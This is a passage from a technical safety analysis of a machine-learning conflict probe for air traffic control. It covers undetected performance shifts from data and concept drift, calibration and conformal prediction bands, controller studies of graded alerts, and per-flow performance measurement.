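Staff at Guam changed a setting, but a learned probe can lose protection without any such change. An undetected performance shift occurs when changes in traffic, data or procedures alter the tool's error rates and no display or monitor reveals it. The STPA covers this under M-1, the engineers' failure to retrain or restrict the probe, but controllers experience it as one or more of the unsafe advisories.

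### How error rates move while the software stays the same

Let P(x) be the share of flights in situation x, and e(x) the probe's average error in that situation. The overall error is

E = Σ P(x) · e(x)

A change in traffic can alter P(x) by putting more flights into situations that the training data covered poorly. It can also alter e(x) by changing what aircraft do in familiar situations. Machine-learning engineers call a change in the inputs data drift, and a change in the relation between input and outcome concept drift. *The Silent Problem* (2022), which is about health care models, describes the pandemic as a severe case of both. Engineers can look for data drift by counting unusual inputs, but this will not detect concept drift, where the inputs look the same as before.

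New aircraft types, unusual weather and heavier traffic all change the inputs. Suppose a neighbouring country closes its airspace for two days and traffic in a sector doubles. Controllers normally let most flights take a shortcut, but now they are too busy to arrange it, so they leave every flight on its filed route. The probe still checks the shortcuts, so it warns of conflicts that will not happen (UA-3) and misses real ones on the filed routes (UA-1). The conflict list looks much as usual, and the controllers have little attention to spare for checking it. The engineers look at monthly figures, which two bad days hardly change.

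When traffic density moves outside the range the function was trained on, this is data drift if density is one of the function's inputs. If density is not an input, the same inputs now lead to a different outcome, which is concept drift. An analyst therefore needs the list of inputs before deciding how to detect a shift.

Changes in procedures and airline habits alter the relation directly. Suppose a new agreement with the next centre requires arrivals to cross the boundary 4,000 feet lower. At 2,000 feet a minute they have to start down two minutes earlier, which is 16 nautical miles at 480 knots. The function still predicts level flight over those 16 miles, so the probe shows no conflict with an aircraft crossing 2,000 feet below. The alert appears only when the radar controller enters the descent, possibly less than five minutes before the loss of separation (UA-6). Until then the prediction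 looks reasonable because the aircraft is still level. The engineers find no unusual inputs and no new software version. Any probability the probe displayed for such pairs would also be wrong.

A changed data feed can have the same effect with no change in the traffic. Many aircraft transmit the height their pilots have selected, and a function may learn to give this more weight than the height the controller enters, because the two nearly always agreed within seconds in the training data. Suppose a new surveillance processor drops the selected height for some aircraft, and the probe's software fills the gap with the present height. A controller enters a climb for one of these aircraft, the function keeps predicting level flight, and no alert appears for the traffic above (UA-2). In Thomas's classes this is an unsafe input. The controller may take the lack of an alert to mean that the climb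 is safe, and the engineers' logs contain a complete record with no error message.

In *FlowATC*, Petit, Torun and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor on aircraft position broadcasts, keeping the irregular intervals at which they arrived. They report that the design stays effective on feeds with fewer positions after it is retrained on them. This is useful if engineers know the feed has changed, but it does not show how a predictor already in service would perform after an unannounced change.

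### When controllers work differently because they have the tool

The probe also changes the traffic it will later be trained on. Suppose that before the probe was introduced, controllers resolved a common crossing conflict by turning one aircraft in 30% of cases and moving it 1,000 feet up or down in the other 70%. Without intervention, the two aircraft would have passed 3 miles apart at the same height, and the turn adds 4 miles to that distance. A function trained on these flights predicts the average, a miss distance of 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 4.2 miles and a height difference of 700 feet. Both are below the thresholds, so the probe alerts.

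The alerts give controllers more time, and they now prefer a small early turn, which they make in 60% of cases. After retraining, the predicted miss distance is 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 5.4 miles, and the alert that had been prompting the turn disappears (UA-1).

Neither the controllers nor the engineers have much reason to suspect this. The controllers see fewer alerts for a crossing they regard as routine, and may take that as an improvement. The engineers see accuracy improve, because the function now predicts the turns better. Ending each training example at the first instruction would break this loop.

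When conflict detection is learned, the detector's alerts can affect the labels used to train its next version. If engineers label a past pair of aircraft as a conflict whenever a controller intervened, an alert makes that label more likely because it prompts controllers to intervene. A conflict the detector missed is more likely to be labeled safe, so the next version learns to repeat the omission. Engineers can check for this only if they logged which alerts the controllers saw.

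*Flight Level Prediction with a Deep Feedforward*, a study of learned climb prediction, gives no rate of missed conflicts, on the grounds that the rate depends on controllers' working methods. If so, a rate measured before the tool was introduced may not hold once controllers have adapted to it, even if the model is not retrained.

### A failing flow inside a good average

In an illustrative example, a probe detects 98% of conflicts, and one flow of traffic accounts for 5% of all conflicts. After a change of procedure, detection falls to 70% on that flow and does not change for the rest of the traffic.

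| | Conflicts | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed flow | 50 | 1 | 15 |
| All other traffic | 950 | 19 | 19 |
| Total | 1,000 | 20 | 34 |
| Share detected | | 98% | 96.6% |

Missed conflicts on the flow have risen fifteenfold, but overall detection has fallen by only 1.4 percentage points. A centre with a limit of 95% would take no action. Separate figures for each flow would show the problem, though with only 50 conflicts the engineers would need a statistical test to rule out chance.

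Even the separate figures can be wrong if engineers use the probe's own learned function to reconstruct what would have happened without the controllers. If that function puts an aircraft in the wrong place, it will classify the pair that the probe missed as harmless. The conflict drops out of the count, so measured detection can stay at 98%. The reconstruction should therefore come from a separate predictor, preferably a conventional one that uses the current routes and procedures.

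A controller who handles 20 conflicts a week will see about one of them on the changed flow. The probe used to miss one conflict a year on that flow and now misses about one every three weeks. If the controller spots the conflict unaided, it may seem like routine work, and nobody reports it. The controller still judges the probe's reliability mostly by its performance on other traffic and before the change.

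The danger on the flow itself may be considerable. If controllers overlook 20% of the conflicts the probe misses, as in the earlier invented example, they would overlook 6% of all conflicts on the changed flow. In that example they overlooked 1% without a probe, so they would do better on this flow without one.

### How large the errors can become

*A Generalized Approach to Aircraft Trajectory Prediction via Supervised Deep Learning*, by Schimpf, Knoblock and colleagues, contains the clearest published comparison of familiar and unfamiliar routes. They wanted to predict aircraft positions to allocate radio frequencies. They trained neural networks on flights along five American routes from two weeks of January 2019, then tested them on a sixth route, from Chicago to New York. The names in the table describe how each network processes the weather and the sequence of positions.

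| Network | Horizontal error, familiar routes (nautical miles) | Horizontal error, new route (nautical miles) | Vertical error, familiar routes (feet) | Vertical error, new route (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution and GRU | 41.7 | 70.6 | 1,159 | 3,200 |
| Convolution and LSTM | 40.5 | 137.2 | 1,175 | 3,207 |
| Self-attention and LSTM | 41.9 | 270.6 | 1,202 | 6,172 |

On familiar routes the three networks were almost equally accurate, but on the new route the worst had nearly four times the horizontal error of the best. An engineer comparing their ordinary test results could not have foreseen this. The flights came from the same two weeks and the same part of the country as some of the training flights, so the researchers rule out unfamiliar weather and blame the networks' lack of exposure to the route.

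The sizes of these errors do not apply to a conflict probe, because the networks predicted a whole flight from its flight plan and the weather, without the radar updates that would correct a 15-minute prediction. The researchers also did not train a network on the Chicago route for comparison, so some of the extra error may arise because that route is hard to predict.

Larsen, Ruocco and colleagues (2025) did include such a comparison in *Learning to Land Anywhere*. They trained models to generate realistic landing tracks at Zürich and then used them for Dublin. They measured how much the generated tracks differed in shape from real ones, ignoring height, so a lower score is better. One type of model scored 29.1 when trained on Dublin traffic and 118.2 when trained only on Zürich traffic. After further training on 5% of the Dublin data, the Zürich model scored 23.2, better than the model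 trained on Dublin alone. Moving a model to another airport is a much bigger change than most that would occur at a centre, and generating typical tracks is easier than predicting where one particular aircraft will go.

The 5% was at most about 1,000 landings. If a changed flow in a sector needed a similar number, a flow of 40 flights a day would reach it in 25 days, but a flow of three a day would take 11 months. M-3, retraining too late, is therefore hard to avoid on quiet flows. Larsen and colleagues also found that the largest remaining errors were on rarely used approaches, such as those from the south-west, even after training on all the Dublin data.

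Training on more varied traffic seems to help. *Amelia* (2024), a benchmark for forecasting aircraft movements on the ground, reports that forecasts at unfamiliar airports improved significantly as the training data covered more airports, although a gap remained.

### Retraining that improves the average

Retraining can help a model adapt when traffic shifts. *Analyzing Flight Delay Prediction Under Concept Drift* (2021) found that flight delay models did better when retrained than when trained only once, if the drifts were frequent enough. But retraining adjusts parameters that all the traffic shares, so predictions for one flow can get worse while the rest improve.

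Suppose again that the old version misses 20 of 1,000 conflicts, including one of the 50 on a particular flow. A new version misses 15, including six on that flow. Overall detection rises from 98% to 98.5%, but detection on the flow falls from 98% to 88%. A team that compares only the totals will release the new version (M-2), and controllers working that flow will face more missed alerts (UA-1) after being told that the probe has improved.

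Schimpf and colleagues found a similar pattern within a single route at an earlier stage of their work. They first trained networks only on flights between New York and Los Angeles, then on all five routes, and compared the errors on the New York–Los Angeles flights. For one network, the mean horizontal error fell from 63.6 to 29.6 miles, but its standard deviation rose from 26.9 to 67.9 miles. The network probably predicted the typical flight much better and a few flights much worse. The other two networks changed in the same direction. Later adjustments to the networks reduced the spread across the five routes.

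Training on more months of recent data does not always help either. *Aeolus* (2025), a dataset for predicting flight delays, includes a test on traffic from September and October 2020. Models trained on March to August 2020, which included the worst of the pandemic disruption, were on average 3.8 percentage points less accurate than models trained on July and August alone. The test concerned delays rather than trajectories, but a centre that retrains its probe during a disruption could likewise end up with a version that performs badly when normal traffic returns.

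### Making the change an input

Engineers can prevent some shifts by adding the conditions that change to the function's inputs. For example, an unusually windy winter will alter the errors of a climb predictor that has no wind data, for no visible reason, but the predictor can adjust if it receives the forecast wind.

Hodgkin, Pepper and Thomas (2026), in *Conditioning Aircraft Trajectory Prediction on Meteorological Data*, tested this for climbs in UK en-route airspace. Their models estimate thrust and airspeed from 14 inputs, including forecast wind and temperature, the airline, the departure airport and the general route. BADA, the standard performance model, then computes the climb from these estimates. Along-track wind and the airline were by far the most important inputs for airspeed.

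Across ten aircraft types and six measures, the predictions were on average about 20% better than those of a model that ignored this context. The gain was about 25% for climb time and climb rate and 10% for airspeed. For the Boeing 737-800, with 30,182 recorded flights, every measure improved by at least 21%. But for the Pilatus PC-12, a small turboprop with 360 recorded flights, the airspeed predictions were between 5% and 13% worse than without the context, a loss that again doesn't show in the average.

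Adding inputs also creates new sources of error. Hodgkin and colleagues put infrequent airlines into a single category called "other". An airline new to the airspace would presumably be put in that category too, and receive predictions based on a mixture of unrelated operators. If a known airline changes its climb speeds, the function will keep applying the old ones until engineers retrain it. The software discards climbs slower than the legal minimum, but a prediction based on an airline's old speeds would normally pass that check.

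The data came from 60 days between May 2019 and April 2020, five from each month, and the test flights came from the same 60 days. Spreading the days over a year reduces the effect of the seasons. Neither this test nor Pepper and colleagues' earlier one, which used a single month, shows how the models would perform in a later year.

Prats and co-authors apply the same idea to airlines' choice of route. Their model learns which route characteristics an airline prefers, so it can predict a route that did not appear in the training data. On short- and medium-range KLM flights over 52 weeks, it made 24.3% fewer wrong predictions than the tool Europe's central flow management used at the time. That figure covers familiar and new routes together. An airline's preferences can also change.

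### Maastricht's route predictor

The longest operational experience comes from EUROCONTROL's centre at Maastricht, which controls the upper airspace over the Low Countries and north-west Germany. EUROCONTROL's *Bridging Research and Operations* (2023) describes the centre's neural-network traffic predictions, introduced in 2018, as the first operational use of AI in air traffic management. The predictions help managers decide which sectors to open and when, but do not warn controllers of conflicts.

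The network predicts a flight's horizontal route through Maastricht's airspace up to six hours before the flight arrives. As of 2018, its training data covered two years of flown trajectories. An article published by Frequentis (2018), a supplier of communications equipment, reports that in the first weeks of testing the network halved the average difference between predicted and actual routes. The test covered about 10% of the centre's traffic, in an area where military activity often changes the routes.

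The network does not predict when a flight will enter the airspace, which depends partly on when it takes off. Dalmau, Ballerini and colleagues developed separate models to predict take-off times in *Improving the Predictability of Take-off Times with Machine Learning*. An hour before a flight was due to leave the gate, their best model reduced the average error in its take-off time from 10 minutes 10 seconds to 7 minutes 8 seconds. An aircraft flying at 480 knots still covers 56 nautical miles in seven minutes. They trained and tested the models on flights from the same three years, 2016 to 2018, after removing the 1% with the largest errors, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would perform during unusual disruption.

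The requirements for Maastricht's predictor include responding to changes in military activity and not depending on waypoint names, the design of military areas or agreements with neighbouring centres (Belkoura, 2021, *Deep-Learning Based Reduction of Uncertainty in MUAC's Operational System*). The engineers therefore give the network coordinates instead of waypoint names and mark the military areas on a grid, so the inputs still make sense if someone renames a waypoint or redraws a military area. This does not prevent concept drift. If a new agreement leads controllers to route flights differently, the coordinates in the flight plan may stay the same and the old prediction will be wrong.

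Belkoura explains that the engineers adjusted the military opening times in the training data to match the flown trajectories. In operation, however, the network has to work from the schedule. Predictions will therefore also get worse if the military starts to depart from its schedule more often, even though the network and the airspace are the same.

The centre also limited where it used the predictor. It began with flows to the east and south-west, added four more in December 2019 after a validation session with controllers, and updated the network in October 2020 to account for surveillance data. By June 2021 the predictor covered 10 to 15% of traffic. Introducing the predictor by flow gives engineers subgroups to monitor and makes it easier to withdraw the predictor from one flow while keeping it on the others.

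Belkoura also requires automatic validation and monitoring, so that operational staff don't have to check the results by hand. This makes the choice of measure important. Belkoura reports accuracy on the south-west flow as a percentage improvement over the filed flight plans. If the average error of the flight plans rose from 20 to 30 miles and the predictor's from 12 to 18, the improvement would stay at 40% even though the predictions had become much worse, so a monitor should also track the absolute error.

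Belkoura also warns that a more accurate predicted trajectory does not always give a more accurate sequence of sectors. A predicted path 2 miles from the real one may cross the corner of a sector that the flight never enters, while a path 8 miles off on the other side gives the correct sequence. Similarly, a conflict probe can miss more conflicts even as its average position error falls.

A newer component predicts when controllers will skip a sector, as they habitually do with some flights. When a flight's path crosses only a small part of a sector, controllers may pass it from the previous sector straight to the next one. Belkoura considers a wrongly predicted skip more serious than a missed one, because it makes a sector look less busy than it will be. If controllers stopped skipping a sector, perhaps because of a new working rule, the component would keep subtracting flights from that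 sector's count until engineers retrained it.

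## Writing requirements for showing confidence

The example probe shows every alert the same way, whether it is based on two aircraft in steady cruise or on a climb that has not begun. Engineers could add a measure of confidence so that controllers can tell the two apart, which would prevent some loss scenarios. But controllers would have more to read, and after a change in traffic the confidence figure may be as wrong as the prediction.

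### Which scenarios a confidence display can interrupt

An alert near the 15-minute limit may depend on a weak prediction (UA-7). A controller who sees that the alert has a 40% chance of being right can check again in a few minutes instead of turning an aircraft at once or dismissing the alert. If many alerts are false (UA-3), the planning controller can check the more likely ones first. If the predicted time is wrong (UA-5), a range of times shows the controller that the aircraft may lose separation sooner than a single estimate would indicate.

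Confidence numbers shown on alerts do not cover conflicts that the probe never detects (UA-1) or the absence of an alert after a new instruction is entered (UA-2). *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025) examines detectors that work from each aircraft's current position and velocity, when both are uncertain. The chance of detecting a conflict is below 50% at the look-ahead limit and rises as the conflict gets closer. But a grazing conflict, in which the aircraft only just breach the separation minimum, can stay undetected.

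Engineers can catch some of these conflicts by using uncertainty to decide when the probe alerts. In the earlier crossing example, a 30-second timing error raised the predicted miss distance from 4 miles to 6.8, and no alert appeared. If errors in such predictions are known to be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.8 miles, the chance that the true distance is below 5 miles is about 26%. The probe would list this pair if its alert threshold were 20%, but not if it were 50%. The lower threshold would also produce more false alerts.

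### What the probe can show

The probe can estimate the probability of a conflict by repeating its calculation with many plausible inputs and counting how often the two aircraft lose separation. *Data-Driven Probabilistic Methodology for Aircraft Conflict Detection Under Wind Uncertainty* (2024) does this for cruising flight with an ensemble forecast, a set of weather forecasts that together represent the uncertainty in the wind. In the simplest version, a loss of separation under 40 of 50 forecasts gives a probability of 80%. The paper reports that this approach is much more accurate than putting confidence limits around the separation distance. But a probability based on wind alone leaves out other uncertainties, such as an instruction that nobody entered.

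**A band around the predicted position** should contain the aircraft's true position in a stated share of cases, such as 95%. The band has to widen with look-ahead time. It also has to be wider for climbs than for cruise, partly because an aircraft's behaviour can change abruptly within a single climb, as Pepper and colleagues point out. According to *Visualization of uncertainty for Air Traffic Controllers*, radar screens show future positions without their uncertainty, and controllers allow for it in their heads.

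The probe should show the time to loss of separation with its range. Suppose 80 of 100 simulated pairs of paths lose separation. The probe can discard the four earliest and four latest times and display the range of the rest, perhaps 7 to 10 minutes. This range leaves out the 20 pairs that pass safely, so the probe has to show the probability of losing separation with it.

The system should indicate when a situation lies outside the traffic it was trained on. To detect this, engineers can measure how far the inputs are from the nearest training examples, or train several networks and compare their predictions. Neither method is likely to reveal concept drift.

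### Checking the numbers

A probe is calibrated if, for every probability p that it displays,

P(conflict | displayed probability = p) = p

To check whether displayed probabilities are accurate, engineers group past alerts by displayed probability and count the real conflicts in each group. Of 200 alerts marked 80%, about 160 should be real, and if the display is accurate, the count will usually fall between 149 and 171. If only 110 are real, the true share is about 55%, and the display overstates confidence. With only 20 alerts, an accurate display could easily produce any count from 13 to 19, so a small sample can hide a large error.

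The average gap over all groups is

gap = Σ (n_b / N) · |r_b / n_b − p_b|

where n_b is the number of alerts in group b, r_b the number that were real, p_b the displayed probability and N the total. Suppose the probe also gave 300 alerts marked 30%, of which 90 were real. That group has no gap, the 80% group has a gap of 25 percentage points, and the average is 10. The average makes the display look better than it is for the alerts on which controllers are most likely to act.

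A display can be well calibrated without being useful. If one alert in six is real, a probe that marks every alert 17% is almost perfectly calibrated, but the controller cannot tell which alert to check first. Errors can also cancel out across traffic flows. If 95 of 100 alerts marked 80% are real on one flow and 65 of 100 on another, the combined rate is exactly 80%, even though the displayed figure is too low for the first flow and too high for the second.

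For a band or a range, the equivalent measure is coverage, the share of cases in which the true value y falls inside the displayed interval B:

coverage = (1/N) · Σ 1[yᵢ ∈ Bᵢ]

Coverage is the fraction of values that fall inside the band, so a 95% band should have a coverage of about 0.95. Engineers could reach that figure by making the bands very wide, so a requirement on coverage also needs a limit on width.

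### Conformal prediction in four steps

Conformal prediction is a way to build bands with a guaranteed coverage from any predictor, including one that nobody can inspect. The usual version works as follows, here for a 95% band around the position ten minutes ahead:

1. Set aside some recorded flights that played no part in training, say n = 999.
2. For each one, measure the distance between the predicted and the actual position. This is the flight's score.
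3. Sort the scores and take the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable share of errors. With α = 0.05 this is the 950th smallest. Suppose it is 6 miles.
4. Draw a circle with a radius of 6 miles around the predicted position of each new flight.

The new flight's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places among the 999 others, so it has a 95% chance of being in the first 950. This holds even for a poor predictor, though its circle is larger. In a test on highway traffic, *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) found that two models' original bands had coverage far from the 95% target, and that conformal prediction brought it close.

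The argument depends on exchangeability, which *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes as a minimal assumption. Exchangeability means that the new flight could swap places with any calibration flight without changing the probabilities. A new procedure breaks this assumption. Suppose that after the change, half the aircraft on one flow end up more than 6 miles from their predicted positions. The display still draws 6-mile circles and labels them 95%. If the flow carries 5% of the traffic, overall coverage falls only to 92.8%. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) treats such guarantees for learned trajectory predictors as valid only in familiar situations and adds a separate fallback controller for unfamiliar ones.

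The guarantee can mislead even when traffic is stable, because it is an average over all flights. If rare aircraft types make up a tenth of the traffic, coverage of 77% for them and 97% for common types still averages 95%. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) argues for treating uncertainty separately in each kind of scenario. Each kind then needs its own calibration data. A 95% band needs at least 19 calibration flights, and with exactly 19 its radius is the largest error among them.

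The guarantee also covers only one moment, but a conflict can occur at any point on the path. With a 95% circle at each of 15 one-minute steps, the chance that the aircraft stays inside all of them could be as low as 25%. Engineers can allow less error at each step, but this makes the circles very wide. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) gets tighter bounds by giving each whole trajectory a single score.

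In air traffic control, the calibration flights, like the training flights, include turns that controllers ordered. Where controllers usually turn an aircraft to avoid a conflict, a prediction band with perfect coverage may therefore lie well away from the path that leads to the conflict.

### Experiments with graded alarms

Even if the confidence numbers are right, people may not make better decisions with them. Psychologists have studied this question since 1988, when Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed likelihood alarm displays, which have several levels of alarm, each with a different chance of being right. According to Wickens and Colcombe's summary of the 1988 results, the graded alarm had no effect on a tracking task that people did at the same time, but it helped them with the alarms when the tracking was difficult.

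The clearest evidence for showing confidence comes from *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk. In a simulated chemical plant job, 44 students did arithmetic while an alarm system checked containers for faults. Each student used one of three displays. All three gave 68 alerts per 100 containers, but two divided the alerts into levels.

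| Display | Alert | Share that were real | Alerts the students acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Alarm | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two alert levels | Alarm | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Two alert levels | Warning | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three alert levels | Alarm | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Three alert levels | Amber warning | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| Three alert levels | Yellow warning | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students with graded alerts made significantly fewer wrong decisions than those with the simple alarm, and students with three levels made the fewest. The whole improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs. Students with graded alerts missed about as many faults and did no better at the arithmetic. The counts in the table may explain why misses did not fall. Students with two levels ignored 40 warnings, of which about 12 would have been real, and students with the simple alarm ignored 30, of which about 13 would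 have been real.

A conflict probe differs from this set-up in two ways. The students had five seconds to decide and no other information, while a controller can look at the tracks and check a weak alert before ignoring it. The researchers also told the students the true percentages after a practice session. Controllers would have equally good information only while the probe stayed calibrated.

Wickens and Colcombe found no general benefit from graded alerts in two experiments with 12 student pilots each. The pilots used a standard alert and a graded one, which added a middle level for aircraft that would pass close to the 3-mile limit. In the first experiment, the graded alert made no difference to how accurately pilots judged conflicts, but their error on the joystick task was about 7% larger. They responded faster with it when the joystick task was easy and more slowly when it was hard.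 In the second experiment, the graded alert reduced accuracy when the joystick task was hard. These pilots could see the traffic themselves, which makes them more like controllers than the students in the chemical plant were. The samples were small, but the worse performance with graded alerts under high workload is a concern for busy sectors.

### What controllers made of probabilities and explanations

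*Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency* (Zou and Borst, 2026) surveyed 12 licensed controllers and 12 drone experts about a future system for managing drones near airports. Drone experts liked the idea of seeing the probability that two aircraft would lose separation. Controllers cared more about where that would happen and how close the aircraft would come. One wrote that "ATC does not control considering probability". Another would increase an inadequate separation whatever the probability. The ratings showed no significant overall difference between the two groups, so the evidence for this contrast comes mainly from comments and a few questionnaire items. More than half the participants expected little extra workload, but they were answering a questionnaire, not handling live traffic.

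Explaining an alert is another way to show how far to trust it. Two European projects tested explanations with controllers, but for software that recommends how to resolve a conflict. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports results from one of them, MAHALO, with 32 controllers in Italy and Sweden. The plainest display showed only the recommended heading. The next added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds, and the fullest also had a written explanation. The amount of explanation had no significant main effect on any measure, though responses tended to be less favourable when there was more explanation.

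Westin and colleagues suggest that the explanations let controllers see how much separation the software was aiming for. Those who preferred a similar distance stayed positive or became more positive, while the others tended to change the recommendation more. If that is right, less agreement may mean that the explanation worked. A centre that judged displays by how often controllers accepted their output could therefore reject one whose explanations work.

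*Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, by Hurter, Degas and colleagues, compared three displays in the ARTIMATION project: a plain solution, a heat map of the options the software had explored, and a step-by-step storyboard. About half of the 21 participants were students close to finishing their training, and the rest were mostly instructors. All the experts preferred the plain solution, mainly because they could decide faster with it. Trust did not differ significantly between the displays. Participants feared that the fuller displays would hide radar information and add to their workload, and thought them better suited to training.

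Other results are more encouraging. In *Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control*, ten participants understood rerouting software significantly better when they saw the constraints it worked under. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers thought aloud as they watched software control a simulated sector. The display marked the aircraft that the software treated as relevant, and the controllers noticed a mistake that a percentage alone would not have revealed. The software gave too much weight to the risk of a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one, even though the 12-knot difference would close the gap by only 3 miles in 15 minutes.

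Better understanding can come with misplaced confidence. *Algorithmic transparency in path planning* (Zou and Borst, 2025) reports an experiment with 40 non-experts. People who saw more of an algorithm's workings answered more questions about it correctly, but they also became more confident in their answers, including the wrong ones.

### Graded or simple alerts

The case for graded alerts is that people already match their response rate to how often alerts are right. If all alerts have the same level, people have to choose which to ignore more or less at random. Multiple levels let them ignore the weak ones, so the "cry wolf" effect persists but shifts to the alerts that matter least.

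The main doubt, which Wiczorek and colleagues raise themselves, is that students may have used the three-level display as a simple alarm with a higher threshold, since they treated yellow warnings almost as if there had been no alert. If so, engineers could get the same benefit by raising the threshold without changing the display. To settle this, an experiment would have to compare the graded display with a simple one set at the middle threshold.

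Another question is whether the levels should represent probability or severity. After the Washington collision, the NTSB asked for alerts that reflect severity. A 95% chance of passing at 4.5 miles is less dangerous than a 30% chance of a collision, but a display graded by probability alone would rank the first higher. One controller in Zou and Borst's survey also objected that "probability may not represent its level of danger very well".

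Designers can also show confidence without numbers. *Solution space path planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) describes a display that the Maastricht centre introduced in 2024, which supports conflict resolution by showing which headings and speeds are safe. Engineers could widen the unsafe zones on such a display when the prediction is uncertain, so the controller would see fewer headings to choose from. None of the studies above tested this.

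None of these experiments measured whether licensed controllers with a full sector catch more conflicts when alerts show a probability. Until someone measures this, a simple alert with a carefully chosen threshold is the safer starting point, and a centre should add confidence levels only if they do better in its own simulator.

### Four testable requirements

The figures below are placeholders, as is the five minutes in UA-6. To decide which alerts were real, engineers should reconstruct the traffic with a separate conventional predictor. C-1 and C-2 apply only if the probe displays a probability or a time range.

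| Requirement | Scenario | Test |
|---|---|---|
| **C-1:** On each flow, between 74% and 86% of the alerts marked 80% are real. Similar limits apply to every other displayed level. | UA-3 and UA-7, class 4: the controller acts on a weak alert, or dismisses a strong one, because the displayed probability is wrong | Count at least 200 alerts per level and flow, pooling similar flows where traffic is light. A perfectly calibrated probe would fail at the 80% level about 3% of the time. |
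| **C-2:** In at least 95% of real conflicts, the aircraft would lose separation no earlier than the start of the displayed time range. Ten minutes ahead, the range is no wider than four minutes. | UA-5, class 1: the probe gives too late a time, and the controllers leave the change too late | Replay time-shifted traffic and report the results separately for level, climbing and descending aircraft. |
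| **C-3:** When a flight lies outside the training traffic, the probe marks that aircraft's label within 12 seconds, whether or not there is an alert, and shows no probability for it. | UA-1, class 1: the function returns a wrong path for an unfamiliar flight, and the controller takes the empty conflict list as reassurance | Leave chosen aircraft types and formations out of the training data, then replay them. The probe must mark 95% of them and no more than 2% of ordinary flights. |
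| **C-4:** In heavy traffic, controllers with the confidence display resolve at least as many conflicts as with simple alerts, and take no more than five seconds longer to respond. | UA-1 and UA-3, class 4: reading the display takes up attention, or a low level leads the controller to ignore a real conflict | Run both displays in a simulator with licensed controllers. Include real conflicts marked as unlikely and others with no alert, and fix the number of participants in advance. |

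C-3 is the only one of the four requirements that puts information on the screen when the probe misses a conflict, because the mark is attached to the aircraft rather than to an alert.

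## Measuring performance before and after the tool goes live

To test a requirement such as C-1, engineers need a careful record of the probe's performance that shows which alerts were real. A centre builds this record in five stages. It replays recorded traffic, puts controllers in a simulator with planted failures, runs the probe silently beside the existing tool, lets controllers use it for part of the traffic, and monitors it for as long as it stays in service. The measures should stay the same throughout so that engineers can compare the stages.

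### Four measures for each flow

| Measure | Definition | How to report it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Conflicts with a first alert at least five minutes before the loss of separation, divided by all conflicts | With missed and late alerts counted separately |
| False alerts per hour | Alerts for pairs that would have passed safely, divided by the hours the sector was open | At similar traffic levels |
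| Warning time | Time from the first alert to the loss of separation if nobody acts | As a median, and as the time that 95% of conflicts exceed |
| Error by look-ahead | Difference between predicted and actual position 2, 5, 10 and 15 minutes ahead | Along the track, across it and in height, keeping the direction of the error |

Even with a median warning time of 11 minutes, one conflict in 20 could come with less than four minutes' warning. The direction of an error also matters because, as in the crossing example, predicting that an aircraft will arrive 30 seconds later than it does can hide a conflict that the opposite error would exaggerate.

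The centre should require all four measures for each flow (a group of flights with roughly the same route and profile), because a good average can hide a flow on which the probe is failing. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) provides a precedent in its Concept Paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024), which includes a EUROCONTROL tool that tells controllers how closely to space aircraft on final approach. The engineers must verify the spacing on the complete test data and on subsets by wake category, wind and the most common aircraft types. They must also compare the results with a physics-based model and investigate the largest differences. The published requirement for that comparison has no pass mark yet and still contains a note that "the real criteria should be defined here".

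The detection rate also depends on how severe the conflicts are. EUROCONTROL's *Model-based performance evaluation of STCA operations* (2010) found that short-term conflict alert systems with different configurations gave alerts for the most severe encounters at similar rates. In milder encounters, systems designed mainly to prevent collisions gave far fewer alerts than those designed to protect separation as well. Suppose a probe detects 99% of conflicts that would bring aircraft within 2.5 miles and 90% of the rest. Its overall rate is 94.5% if the two kinds are equally common and 97.2% if four in five are of the closer kind. A centre should therefore report the two rates separately.

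### Counting the conflicts that controllers prevented

Calculating the detection rate requires a count of all conflicts, including those that controllers resolved before anything happened. Each of the three ways to get this count has a serious weakness.

Engineers can rebuild each flight with a conventional predictor that starts just before the controller's instruction, but the number of conflicts they count then depends on that predictor's accuracy. Suppose there were 1,000 real conflicts, and the engineers find 900 of them but wrongly add 100 harmless pairs. A probe that detects 98% of real conflicts would detect 882 of the 900. If it also alerts for 20 of the harmless pairs, its measured detection rate is 902 out of 1,000, or about 90%. Engineers can reduce this error by rebuilding each pair many times with different winds and climb rates, and reporting the borderline pairs separately.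 They still won't find conflicts that the previous sector's controller resolved before the recording began.

The second way is to run an independent conventional probe on the same traffic. Suppose it finds 450 conflicts that reviewers confirm, and the learned probe finds 435 of these, or 96.7%. The learned probe also finds 45 confirmed conflicts that the conventional one missed. If the two probes' errors were unrelated, both would have missed about 15 × 45 / 435, or one or two, conflicts. The true number is probably higher, because both probes will miss a conflict caused by a heading that nobody entered. EASA gives a similar warning about duplicated systems and advises applicants to check that the systems' errors are uncorrelated.

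Incident reviews provide the firmest evidence, since investigators can establish what the aircraft did. But a missed alert produces an incident only when the controllers also overlook the conflict. In a sector with five conflicts a day, a probe that misses 2% will miss about 37 a year. If controllers overlook 5% of those, about two a year will become losses of separation. Doubling the miss rate would raise that to about four, but even without any change, about one year in nine would have four or more by chance. Reviewers can get more cases by including every justified short-term conflict alert that had no earlier alert from the probe.

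A centre needs all three. It can use the rebuilt conflicts for the routine count, have a controller review disagreements between the two probes, and use incidents to check both.

### Replay of recorded traffic

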